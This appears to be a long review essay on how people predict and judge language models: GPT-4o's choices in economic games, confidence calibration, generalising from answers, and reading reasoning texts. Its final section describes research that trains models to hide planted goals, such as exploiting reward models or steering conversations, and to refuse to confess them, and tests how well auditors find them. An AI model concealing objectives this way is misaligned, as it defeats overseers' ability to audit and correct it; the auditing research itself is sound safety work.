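| Give some of 100 tokens, each worth two to the stranger | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
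| Give some of 100 tokens, each worth half a token to the stranger | 27.9 | 29.7 | 38.6 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma (%) | 57.3 | 51.2 | 10.1 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Guess two thirds of the average guess, from 0 to 100 | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In this version, a player earned ten tokens more by defecting, whatever the other did, but both earned more if both cooperated than if both defected.

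### How far the predictions moved towards the model

The fifth column of the table gives the relative prediction accuracy, which places the average prediction on a line between what people chose and what the model chose. For each problem it is

$$r = \frac{d_{\text{people}}}{d_{\text{people}} + d_{\text{model}}}$$

where $d_{\text{people}}$ is the distance from the average prediction to the participants' own average choice, and $d_{\text{model}}$ is the distance from the average prediction to the model's average choice. A score of 1 means that the average prediction matched the model, and 0 means that it matched people. When participants divided 100 tokens, they gave 27.27, predicted 31.68 for the model, and the model gave 48.94. The prediction was 17.26 tokens from the model and 4.41 from people, so

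$$r = \frac{4.41}{4.41 + 17.26} \approx 0.20$$

Participants correctly predicted the direction in which the model's choices would differ from people's, but they underestimated the difference. Their predictions moved at most a fifth of the way from people's typical choices to the model's. Scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 across the nine problems, and the 95% confidence interval was below 0.5 for every problem. He and colleagues call this pattern anthropomorphic projection, meaning that people assume an AI system will choose much as people typically do.

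The score uses distances and ignores direction, so it can reward a prediction that moves the wrong way. In the first gamble, people staked 32 tokens and the model staked 12. Participants predicted that the model would stake 36, so they expected it to be bolder than people when it was far more cautious. The formula still gives 0.15, almost the same as in problems where participants' predictions moved towards the model's actual choice. If the score could fall below zero, it would be about −0.22 here.

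The five giving problems show more about what participants missed than any single score does. An agent that wanted both people to end up with equal amounts would give 33 tokens when each one doubles and 67 when each one halves. GPT-4o gave 64 when they doubled and 39 when they halved. Giving more when it did more good counts against the desire for equal outcomes that GPT-4o's near-even split of 100 tokens might suggest. Participants predicted 33 and 30, so they expected the exchange rate to make hardly any difference. They also underestimated how much the odds would affect GPT-4o's gambles. It staked 12% of its tokens when the odds were barely favourable and 62% when they were good, while participants predicted 36% and 48%.

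He and colleagues didn't ask participants what they thought the model wanted, so we can only infer their attributions from these numbers. And since GPT-4o was acting for a user, its choices may reflect its estimate of what the user wanted. A participant who expected it to try to do what the user would like, and who thought most users aren't very generous, would have had a sensible view of the assistant but still predicted too little giving.

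### People who choose differently predict differently

The last column of the table measures self-projection, people's tendency to expect the model to choose as they would. It gives the slope of a line relating participants' predictions to their own choices. In the 100-token giving problem the slope was 0.35, so participants who gave ten more tokens predicted, on average, that the model would give about 3.5 more. On that line, a person who gave nothing would predict 22 tokens, and a person who gave half would predict 40. The more generous person's prediction would be closer to GPT-4o's 49 even if both people knew the same amount about the model.

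All nine slopes were positive, from 0.15 to 0.49. Careless answers tend to flatten the slope, and when He and colleagues corrected for this in the six gambling and giving problems, the estimates rose to between 0.41 and 0.55. The two kinds of projection can also be separated in their data. In every problem, the slope and the relative prediction accuracy added up to well below 1, whereas they would add up to 1 if people simply expected the model to choose somewhere between their own choice and its real one.

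Participants might have remembered their earlier answers and repeated them. The tenth problem, giving away some of 200 tokens, guards against this because no participant had made that choice before. People who had been generous in the other giving problems still predicted that the model would be more generous. Participants' choices in the gambles explained at most about 4% of the variation in predictions, compared with 10% to 18% for their choices in the giving problems. He and colleagues conclude that people project a trait, such as their own generosity, and not only a remembered number.

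Participants could also have produced this result by projecting their own tastes onto the user. If they assumed that the chatbot would try to please its user, and that the user was someone like them, their predictions would match their own tastes even if they thought the chatbot had none. Researchers could test this by telling a second group that the chatbot was choosing for itself, or for a user whose tastes the instructions described.

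Experience with generative AI didn't improve people's predictions. Those who used it at least two days a week or paid for a subscription projected about as much as others and made almost exactly the same errors. People who had used a text chatbot projected slightly more than those who hadn't, though few participants had never used one. Copying text from the page was the only habit clearly associated with better predictions. The 11% of participants who did this at least once made errors about 15% smaller, possibly because some of them asked a language model for the answer.

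This is less surprising given that someone can use a chatbot every day for emails and recipes without ever seeing it divide money with a stranger. They practice using the system but get no feedback on the kind of prediction participants made in the experiment. Feedback improved people's guesses about survey respondents, but He and colleagues gave participants none until the study was over.

### The same problems, with people as the target

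In September 2025, He and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, also living in the United States, who predicted the average choice of other participants instead of a chatbot's. Self-projection was about as strong as with the chatbot. The slopes for people ran from 0.22 to 0.59, and the slope for the chatbot was on average 87% as large.

However, participants' average predictions were far more accurate for other people than for GPT-4o. Their average prediction of how many tokens out of 100 would be given was off by 4 for people and 17 for GPT-4o. In the prisoner's dilemma, it was off by 1 percentage point for people and 41 for GPT-4o.

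Part of this difference follows from the arithmetic of averages. If everybody predicted their own choice, the average prediction about people would equal the average choice, and the group would look perfectly informed even though nobody had thought about anyone else. Individual predictions were less accurate than the group average. We can calculate from the averages and the spread of the predictions that the typical individual error (root mean square) in the 100-token giving problem was about 21 tokens for predictions about people and 31 for predictions about GPT-4o. People were still easier to predict, but the error was smaller by about a third rather than by a factor of four.

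People projected their own choices onto GPT-4o about as much as onto other people, but their predictions were less accurate. This matters for Westra and Spaulding's dispute because Westra defends projection on the grounds that it suits the environment in which people use it. When people predict other people's choices, projection gets the average right but misjudges individuals with unusual tastes. When they predict GPT-4o's choices, the average can also be wrong, by an amount that depends on how far the model differs from people.

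The amount of projection isn't unreasonable in itself. Cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma predicted a cooperation rate 15 points higher for GPT-4o than defectors did, and 22 points higher for people. Dawes's argument implies a gap of 33 points between participants who knew nothing except their own choice. But a person's own choice is much better evidence about other Americans than about a language model, so we'd expect a careful reasoner to project much less onto the model. Participants projected somewhat less onto the chatbot in most of the giving problems, where the slope for the chatbot was 63% to 75% of the slope for people. In the gambles, they projected slightly more onto the chatbot than onto people.

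### How misjudging a model leads people to delegate too much

He and colleagues also worked out how these mistakes would affect someone deciding whether to let a model choose for them. In their example, a person is deciding how much to give to a charity, and the right amount depends on how effective the charity is and how generous the person wants to be. The person can research the charity, guess without research, or let the model decide. Delegating saves effort, but the person is worse off if the model's choice differs from what they would have wanted. Both kinds of projection lead people to underestimate that difference, so they delegate when they should have done the research or trusted their own guess.

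Some made-up numbers show how a better model can leave a user worse off. Suppose a bad donation loses points equal to the square of its error in tokens, and guessing loses 100 points on average. A model always gives 24 tokens too many, which loses 576 points. A user who notices only half of this bias expects it to give 12 too many and lose 144 points, which is worse than guessing, so she keeps the decision. The company then improves the model so that it gives only 16 too many. She now expects an error of 8 and a loss of 64 points, so she hands over the decision whenever the effort of research would be worth more than 64 points to her. She actually loses 256 points. The improved model leaves her worse off because its bias is now small enough for her to delegate, but still too large for delegating to beat guessing.

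Self-projection has an equally odd effect. People with slightly more unusual tastes can end up better off, because they realise that the model won't suit them. Suppose a model always does what suits the average person, but users think its choice will be 40% of the way from the average person's ideal to their own. Someone whose ideal donation is 16 tokens from the average expects the model to miss by 9.6 tokens and lose them 92 points. That seems better than guessing, so they delegate, and they actually lose 256 points. Someone whose ideal is 17 tokens from the average expects to lose 104 points by delegating, so they guess instead and lose at most 100.

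He and colleagues conclude that people delegate too much, but they derive this only for cases where a model's biases cancel out across problems or where users don't differ from one another. GPT-4o gave away more than people did in every giving problem, so its bias didn't cancel out there. A very generous user who expected it to behave like an average person would underestimate how well it suited her, and might delegate too little.

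Participants also had nothing to delegate, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that, in tasks on grammar, travel and questions about images, people who believed more strongly that an AI would be correct were substantially more likely to hand decisions to it. After new evidence, they changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes's rule required. However, these beliefs were about whether the AI would be correct, not whether it would share the user's preferences.

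### What people expect from a model as an opponent

To choose well in a game against a model, people have to anticipate what it will do. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played the guessing game from the last row of the table for a prize of £3. If every player reasons that the others will guess low, and that the others expect the same, all the guesses fall to zero, though real players seldom go that far. The students chose 29 on average against two other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who chose zero was 4% against students and 15% against the models.

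Six of the eleven students who chose zero against the models said the models would be able to reason their way to zero. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number and sharing the prize. Both expectations were wrong, as the models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, each chose 50. Some of the difference between how the students played against people and against models may reflect practice, because they always played against people first. The difference was also smaller and no longer statistically significant without the session in which this version of the game came first.

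The mistake did not reduce the students' winnings. When both opponents choose 50, any whole number below 50 wins. For example, a guess of zero makes the average 33.3 and the target 22.2, which is closer to zero than to 50. A researcher looking only at the winnings would have concluded that these students understood the models very well.

Participants in He and colleagues' study made the opposite error in a version with many more players. They predicted that GPT-4o would choose 49, about what people choose, but it chose 24. Both groups would have done better if they had swapped models. It may matter which model people face, because smaller models guessed close to 50 and larger ones much lower in research published in the Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization, according to The Brighter Side of News' *AI models tested in a classic economics game reveal major differences*. Dolan (2026),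 in *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI*, adds that models failed to spot dominant strategies, which are choices that do at least as well as any other whatever the opponent does. Someone who assumes that a large model reasons better than people would therefore predict some of its moves correctly but not others.

Models' behavior in the prisoner's dilemma varies just as much. GPT-4o cooperated 10% of the time in He and colleagues' single-round game. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), several openly available models cooperated more than people over repeated rounds. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated games in the laboratory, most of them against GPT-5.2, which cooperated in the first round at least 90% of the time and rarely defected first. Cooperating can benefit a player in a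 repeated game, so the newer model isn't necessarily kinder than GPT-4o. But nobody could predict both models' choices from a general idea of how cooperative AI is.

Anwar and Georgalos's participants cooperated in 49% of rounds when they couldn't communicate with GPT-5.2, and in 84% when they could chat with it before each game. Without the chat, they may have distrusted the model, or they may have expected it to cooperate and taken advantage. Anwar and Georgalos cite earlier experiments by Karpus and colleagues (2021) in which people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human, yet cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. Asking people to predict what a model will do is therefore a better measure of their expectations than observing how they treat it.

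Predictions can also be confused with opinions about what a model *ought* to do. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) surveyed 2,658 people in Britain and the United States about models that divide money for someone. Participants generally rated a given split as less appropriate from a model than from a person, although the most common ratings were the same. These ratings measure a social norm rather than a prediction, since someone could hold a model to a high standard and still expect it to fall short.

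*Predicting the Machine* (2026) asked 794 participants to predict how AI and human players would act in a game where players decide how much to contribute to a shared fund. Participants made larger errors about the AI players than about the human ones, and the errors tended to go in the same direction. In a second study with 314 people, describing the AI as intentional instead of mechanical substantially reduced the errors. The description improved people's starting expectations but not how they learned from feedback.

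This result fits interpretationism, since it suggests that attributing intentions can improve prediction. But it may not hold for every model. If the AI players contributed roughly as people do, any description that made participants think of a person would have improved their predictions. The same description could worsen predictions of GPT-4o's gambles.

### What a result about GPT-4o can still show

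There appears to be no published replication of He and colleagues' experiment with a 2026 model, or with participants outside the United States. In their own data, accuracy depended heavily on the model. When they compared the same predictions with the choices of three other models from the same period, relative prediction accuracy ranged from 0.03 to 0.94. In the 100-token giving problem, participants predicted on average that the model would give 31.7 tokens. This was 17 too low for GPT-4o but almost exactly right for the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which gave 31.4. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 89 and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave nothing.

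Participants didn't know which model they were predicting, so some of their error was unavoidable. A sensible person who was unsure might have aimed for the middle of the range, and the four models' average in that problem was 42. In the first gamble the average was 41, which was closer than GPT-4o's 12 to the participants' prediction of 36. But not knowing the model doesn't explain the errors in two other tasks. All four models were much more willing than people to wait for a larger payment, and all four guessed between 22 and 34 in the guessing game. Participants predicted close to the human average in both tasks, so they were wrong about every model tested.

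The anthropomorphic projection scores therefore compare chatbots' choices with public expectations as both stood in early 2025. A newer model that writes out its reasoning before answering might choose quite differently, and people who have since seen such models work might expect different choices.

The self-projection finding should hold for longer, because measuring it doesn't involve GPT-4o's choices. The slope compares participants with one another, so it would have been the same if GPT-4o had given away everything or nothing. It means that people with different tastes held incompatible expectations of the same system. It also suggests that if people in one country are more generous than those in another, they will expect more generosity from the same model.

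Personalisation could make users' predictions more accurate without improving their understanding of the model. A model that has a record of how its user divided money before may start to choose as that user would, so users who predict that it will make the same choice as them would be right more often.

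## Experiments on judging what a model knows and how it reasons

Many of the questions people ask a chatbot have correct answers, unlike the question of how many tokens to give a stranger. Users must judge whether the model knows the answer, and researchers can check those judgements by scoring the model's answers. These experiments come close to testing how accurately people attribute beliefs to a model, but someone can correctly judge that a model will get a question wrong without knowing what it believes instead.

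### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence in a model's answers can be good or bad in two respects, which researchers measure separately. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. For example, of the answers that a well-calibrated person is 80% confident in, about 80% are correct. To measure this, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

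$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\right|$$

Here $N$ is the total number of answers and $n_m$ is the number in bin $m$. The average confidence in that bin is $\text{conf}_m$, and the share of its answers that are correct is $\text{acc}_m$. A lower value is better.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

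Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. It is 80% confident in five answers, four of them correct, and 40% confident in the other five, two of them correct. Its calibration error is zero. There are 6 × 4 = 24 ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 12 of these pairs and ties in 10. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (12 + 5)/24 = 0.71. The table compares the model with three users who judge the same ten answers.

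| Who | Confidence | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 80% in five answers, 40% in five | 0 | 0.71 |
| Ana | 90% in every answer | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 60% in every answer | 0 | 0.50 |
| Carla | 95% in the six correct answers, 85% in the four wrong ones | 0.37 | 1 |

Ben is perfectly calibrated, but his confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to check. Carla has the worst calibration of the four, yet she could find every mistake by checking the answers she is least sure of.

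### What people learn from a model's explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used both measures to compare people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from academic and professional exams, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. For the exam questions, the model's confidence was the probability it gave the letter it chose, divided by the total probability it gave all four letters. For the trivia questions, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave "true".

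In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation. They estimated the probability that each answer was correct, without seeing the model's confidence. The AUC for the models' own confidence was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.75 for PaLM2 and 0.78 for GPT-4o. For the participants' estimates, it was 0.59, 0.60 and 0.59 respectively. The models' internal probabilities were therefore quite informative about which answers were wrong, but participants learned very little of this from the explanations.

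Participants also had much higher calibration error than the models, and on the exam questions this was mainly because they were overconfident in the models' answers. The choice of questions may explain part of this gap. Steyvers and colleagues spread them fairly evenly across the models' confidence levels, which probably brought in more questions that the models were unsure about than a random sample would have. GPT-3.5 got 55% of its questions right and PaLM2 got 50%, so even someone who knew how well these models usually did could have been overconfident here. But this wouldn't explain the poor discrimination, because overestimating every answer's chance of being right by the same amount doesn't change the AUC.

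A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the confidence expressed in the models' answers (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and the length of the explanations (long, short or none). People were much less confident in an answer when it was worded as not sure, and more confident when the explanation was longer. For GPT-3.5, the typical long explanation had 115 words and the typical short one had 34. The extra words did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones, as the AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

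Since people respond to this wording, a model could help them by using uncertain wording when its internal confidence is low. To estimate the benefit, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. Both gaps became smaller, although people's calibration was generally still worse than the models'. This was a simulation, since no participant used a system whose wording always matched. People who used one might learn to rely more on the wording, which would make the real benefit larger.

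On the exam questions, participants also chose an answer themselves. Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped them judge the model's answers but didn't improve their own choices. This is presumably because people who could tell that the model was probably wrong still didn't know the right answer, though outside the experiment they could have looked it up. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

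Despite its title, the study measured how much people trusted the model's answers, not what they believed about its state of mind. The two can differ, since a user might think that a model is completely certain and also wrong. To test attributions of confidence, researchers would have to ask people how sure *the model* is and compare their replies with the model's own confidence, though Keeling and Street doubt that token probabilities measure it. The study came closest to such a test when it examined the effect of wording. People who became less confident after reading "I am not sure" had probably taken it as a report of the model's own doubt.

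### How well models report their own confidence

Users can't see token probabilities, but they can ask a model how confident it is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) comp  ared stated confidence with accuracy for 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, stated confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The models were most overconfident on harder tasks, such as logic puzzles, and mostly underconfident on easier ones, such as science trivia. People show the same pattern when they judge their own answers, and psychologists call it the hard-easy effect.

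This effect is difficult to study with ordinary questions because harder questions usually differ in other ways too. Michael and colleagues therefore wrote a test in which only the difficulty changes. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person reached. The model guesses the age at death, then estimates the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the real probability. The models' average confidence rose as the range widened, but by less than the real probability did. For a guess within one year, their confidence was 34% and the real probability was about 10%. For a guess within 20 years, their confidence was 81% and the real probability was 92%.

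The five models that developers marketed as reasoning models did far better on this test. On average, their stated confidence correlated with the real probability at 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other six, and their calibration error was 0.04, compared with 0.15. This makes matched wording look more promising than it did with the older models. However, a model can easily work out that guessing within one year is harder than guessing within 20. It may be much worse at detecting that it has misunderstood a logic puzzle.

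A user who has heard that AI is overconfident might discount all of a model's confidence statements. This would make the user's judgements worse on the easy question sets, where most of the models were underconfident.

### Generalising from one answer to another

People often decide what to use a model for after seeing it succeed or fail at something else. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task, from law to logic puzzles.

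Most randomly chosen pairs of questions had no effect on people's estimates. To find pairs that did, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on earlier responses and used it to select later questions. BERT predicted fairly well whether someone would change their estimate (AUC of 0.81), so people's generalisations follow regular patterns. People were more likely to change their estimates after seeing a failure than a success.

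Many of these generalisations were wrong. For example, the model Llama-2 70B solved a puzzle about football players swapping positions, which made people more confident that it would solve another puzzle with almost the same wording, but it failed the second puzzle.

Vafa and colleagues point out that such mistakes can make a better model less useful. Suppose one model can only do arithmetic, and its user realises this and gives it nothing else. A second model can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. Its user sees it solve a hard problem and gives it all three kinds of problem. If there are equal numbers of each kind, the first model gets everything it is given right, while the second gets a third of its problems wrong.

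To see whether this happens with real models, they scored people's expectations of eight models by

$$yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

averaged over many questions and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Here $b$ is the person's confidence that the model will be right, and $y$ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to the model's mistakes. At $\alpha = 1$, which suits someone who uses a model whenever they are more than 50% confident in it, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. At $\alpha = 99$, which suits someone who requires 99% confidence, it had the worst, 0.379.

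This result rests on tiny differences between models, but it has attracted attention because it suggests that people are most dangerously wrong about the most capable one. The best score at $\alpha = 99$ was 0.392. With so much weight on mistakes, the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong, so their average confidence on those questions must have been between 60% and 65% for all eight models. The confidence figures were BERT's estimates of what people would think, since the researchers couldn't ask people about every pair. The more robust finding is that people expected all the models to succeed on many questions that they failed.

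In a small additional study, participants generalised better from people's answers than from an AI's, in that their confidence matched performance more closely. The answers were to high school chemistry questions and logic puzzles, and participants knew that each came from either a person or an AI, but not which. He et al. summarise this as people doing well with human agents and poorly with language models, which is a broad conclusion to draw from 585 pairs of questions on two tasks, with answers from only 15 people. Since participants didn't know who had answered, the difference can't come from their thinking about machines differently. The same rule of thumb probably worked better for people because what a person knows tends to go together in familiar ways.

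These judgements about what a model can do overlap with attributions of knowledge, since "it knows chemistry" implies that it will answer most chemistry questions correctly. But they reveal little about which false beliefs people attribute to the model. One physics question in the study by Steyvers and colleagues is about what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, which is their velocity. Someone who predicts that a model will get this wrong hasn't said whether it thinks the answer is mass, momentum or kinetic energy. Researchers could test belief more directly by asking people which answer the model will give.

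### Expecting AI to find hard what people find hard

One reason people might generalise badly is that they assume a task that is hard for people is also hard for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested this in *Human Learning about AI*. They gave 414 multiple-choice problems from international school maths tests to people online and to ChatGPT 3.5, and defined a problem's difficulty as the percentage of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT got 82% of the problems right, and people got 67%. ChatGPT failed about as often on problems that people found easy as on those they found hard.

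Then 911 new participants predicted how ChatGPT would do on some of these problems, and another 222 predicted how a randomly chosen person would do. For every ten-point increase in difficulty, predicted success fell by about 6.6 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants expected ChatGPT to get about 90% of the easiest problems right and 65% of the hardest. They were too optimistic about the easy problems and too pessimistic about the hard ones.

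Participants may have predicted a smaller drop for ChatGPT because they thought of it as a person who is very good at maths. The most optimistic tenth of those who predicted a *person's* performance had nearly the same slope (3.5 points) as those who predicted ChatGPT's. The smaller drop therefore doesn't necessarily show that people only partly rely on what humans find difficult when they predict how well AI will do.

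If they did, an easy mistake should shock them more than a hard one. Suppose that a strong student gets 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones right, and a weak student gets 70% and 20%. Before seeing any answers, a teacher thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the student fails an easy problem, the probability that the student is strong falls to

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.30} \approx 0.14$$

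If the student fails a hard problem, the estimate falls only to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.80), or about 0.33. A success raises it to 0.58 on an easy problem and to 0.75 on a hard one. This reasoning works for students, but not for a system that fails easy and hard problems equally often, because its failures are equally informative on both.

Participants reasoned about ChatGPT in roughly this way. After it solved one problem, their confidence that it would solve another rose more if the first had been hard. The estimated difference was about 13 points between problems 80 points apart in difficulty. After it failed, their confidence fell more if the problem had been easy, but this effect was only about half as strong.

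Someone who knows nothing else about an AI can reasonably guess that it finds the same things hard as people do, so a further experiment gave 117 people a chance to learn otherwise. They repeatedly assigned maths problems to a person or an AI and saw whether their choice succeeded. People solved 78% of the problems in one set and 23% in a set that was harder for them, while the AI solved 66% of each. It was therefore best to assign the first set to people and the second to the AI. After 60 rounds, participants made a final choice for each set.

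Participants made worse choices when the AI seemed humanlike. Of those who saw it with a name and answers that appeared as if someone were typing, 34% chose the AI for both sets, compared with 15% of those who saw a nameless "black box". The share who made the best choice was 55% with the humanlike AI and 73% with the black box. In *Predicting the Machine*, a humanlike description instead improved predictions, perhaps because the AI players there behaved more like people.

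Dreyfuss and Raux also studied Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice and sometimes answers the wrong question. For example, a parent might ask which car seat to buy and get advice about where in the car to install one, or about baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person is more likely to make the first mistake. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real errors that other parents had rated as equally useless. Some parents saw errors that a reasonable person might make, and others saw stranger ones. Afterwards, 49% of the first group and 39% of the second chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles. The stranger errors also reduced trust by 75% more.

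Dewey was usually accurate, so parents who gave up on it because of one bizarre error were probably misjudging it. A parent who saw the baby food answer may have thought that Dewey didn't know what a car seat was. The experiment didn't record such beliefs about Dewey's understanding, only how much parents trusted it and expected of it.

The earlier *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) also found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. It used a different method, so it isn't a replication, but it makes it less likely that the result depends on ChatGPT or on maths. The main experiments all used models from 2024 or earlier. A current model would probably solve nearly all of the school problems, so people would underestimate it even more on the hard ones, but their confidence in it on the easy ones would be about right.

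### Following a model's reasoning

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) studied whether readers can tell how the steps in a model's reasoning text depend on one another. Reading such a text seems to be a more direct way to find out what a model thinks. Whether the text includes everything that affected the answer is a separate problem.

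The researchers used texts that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written while solving simple maths problems. To test whether one sentence depended on an earlier one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept the rest of the text before the later one, and had the model write the later one again. If the new version meant something different, they counted the later sentence as depending on the deleted one. The software always picked the most probable token, so chance could not cause a difference. A second language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were in meaning, and the researchers used only the clear cases. They checked 200 of its ratings by hand and found no mistakes.

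For each of 50 target sentences, 80 people with university degrees chose which one of four earlier sentences it depended on. They saw how the target sentence would begin if the correct sentence were missing. On average they were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. People who used AI more often did no better, nor did those with a background in science or technology. Spending longer on a question didn't help either.

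Participants were not much more accurate as a group than individually. On 25 of the questions, at least half of them chose the same answer, far more agreement than random guessing would produce. But the most popular answer was right on only 10 of these questions (40%, though the paper's abstract says 42%), a score that someone guessing at random would match or beat about 7% of the time. Accuracy was even lower on the questions where more people agreed. One would expect this pattern if readers share the same mistaken assumptions about how such a text works.

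One question shows why the task was hard for readers. James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the model must calculate the total distance. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model instead wrote something about what it should find first. A reader would naturally choose the earlier sentence in which the model repeats the facts of the problem, including the 60 metres.

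But the natural choice isn't obviously a misunderstanding. The problem also gives the length of a sprint, so the model could still find it there after the researchers deleted the sentence that repeats it. Deleting a sentence shows whether the model needed it, but a model can use a sentence it doesn't need. The test also counts any clear change in the next sentence, even if the model would make the same point a sentence later and reach the same total. A low score therefore shows that people can't predict how an edit will change the text, but it is weaker evidence that they misunderstand how the model reached its answer.

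Participants were also right more often about DeepSeek-R1 (38%) than about Qwen-3 (21%, slightly worse than guessing). Some models' texts may be easier to follow than others. But there were only 50 questions in total, so the particular sentences could account for some of the difference.

Of all these tasks, this one comes closest to how people explain each other's behaviour. "It wrote 60 metres because it had read that in the problem" gives a reason that involves a belief. But a participant could have been right about that and still scored zero on the question about James. A fairer test might change the 60 in the earlier sentence to 50, leave the problem as it was, and ask people what total the model will reach. Someone who predicts 450 metres expects the model to use the number in its earlier sentence, while someone who predicts 540 expects it to use the number in the problem. Running the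 model would show who was right.

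## How well researchers identify a model's goals

Ordinary users see little beyond a model's replies. Researchers can also run the same situation a thousand times, change one sentence of the instructions or read the model's activations, so they should be better able than anyone else to identify its goals. Checking their accuracy requires someone who already knows what those goals are. The clearest tests therefore use a planted goal, which is a goal or tendency that experimenters have deliberately trained into a model.

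### Finding a goal that someone planted

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026). One technique from the 2025 project was to have the model write the user's next message, because a model that has learned to conceal its objective as the Assistant may still reveal it when writing as the user.

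Three of the four teams identified the model's goal, but four teams is a very small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. All four were also looking for the same goal in the same model, and human teams can't repeat the test once they know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI investigator so that they could repeat the game many times. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant, PRISM-4, with one of 14 planted behaviours. One version subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, and another steers conversations towards emotional attachment. They trained some versions on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown it. They then used one of two methods to train each version not to confess, which made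 56 models in total.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens of its own, then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. Another model judged whether any of the ten was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool, which generated many fragments of plain text for the model to continue. Averaged across tools, its success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

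According to *Lessons from building a model organism testbed*, researchers began planting problems in models partly because it was unclear whether studying activations revealed anything that the outputs didn't. The AuditBench results are not very encouraging, since the three best tools used only inputs and outputs. A tool that altered the activations to make a model more honest lowered the investigator's success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often reported misalignment they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

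The investigator also sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. One model became far peppier as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described this, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy. People make the same kind of mistake when they conclude that a cheerful person wants approval.

Ten guesses is a generous allowance, since an investigator that knew the list of 14 behaviours and named ten at random would succeed 71% of the time. Haiku didn't have the list, so 58% is a real achievement, but it means only that one of the ten guesses was right. A developer deciding how to retrain the model would want to know which one. The answer key also mostly records what a model does, not what it wants. Someone who correctly says that a model flatters its users hasn't established whether it wants their approval, wants them to feel good, or has no desire that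 explains the flattery.

### Planted goals compared with ordinary ones

Testing researchers on planted goals is similar to Spaulding's proposal to test mindreading on actors, because in both cases the experimenters decide the right answer in advance. PRISM-4 is even a role, like an actor's character. But actors normally try to make their characters understandable, while Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to hide what they were doing.

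A planted goal may be easier to find than one that arose in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a network, whereas an ordinary goal might be spread more widely. The investigator also knew there was something to find.

There are also reasons to expect the opposite. A goal that arose in ordinary training would probably have some connection to what the developers rewarded, which would give investigators a place to start. By contrast, one of the planted behaviours was to become increasingly defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects, which nobody would guess from how companies train assistants. Ordinary models are also not usually trained to avoid confessing a particular goal, though a sufficiently capable model might hide one without such training.

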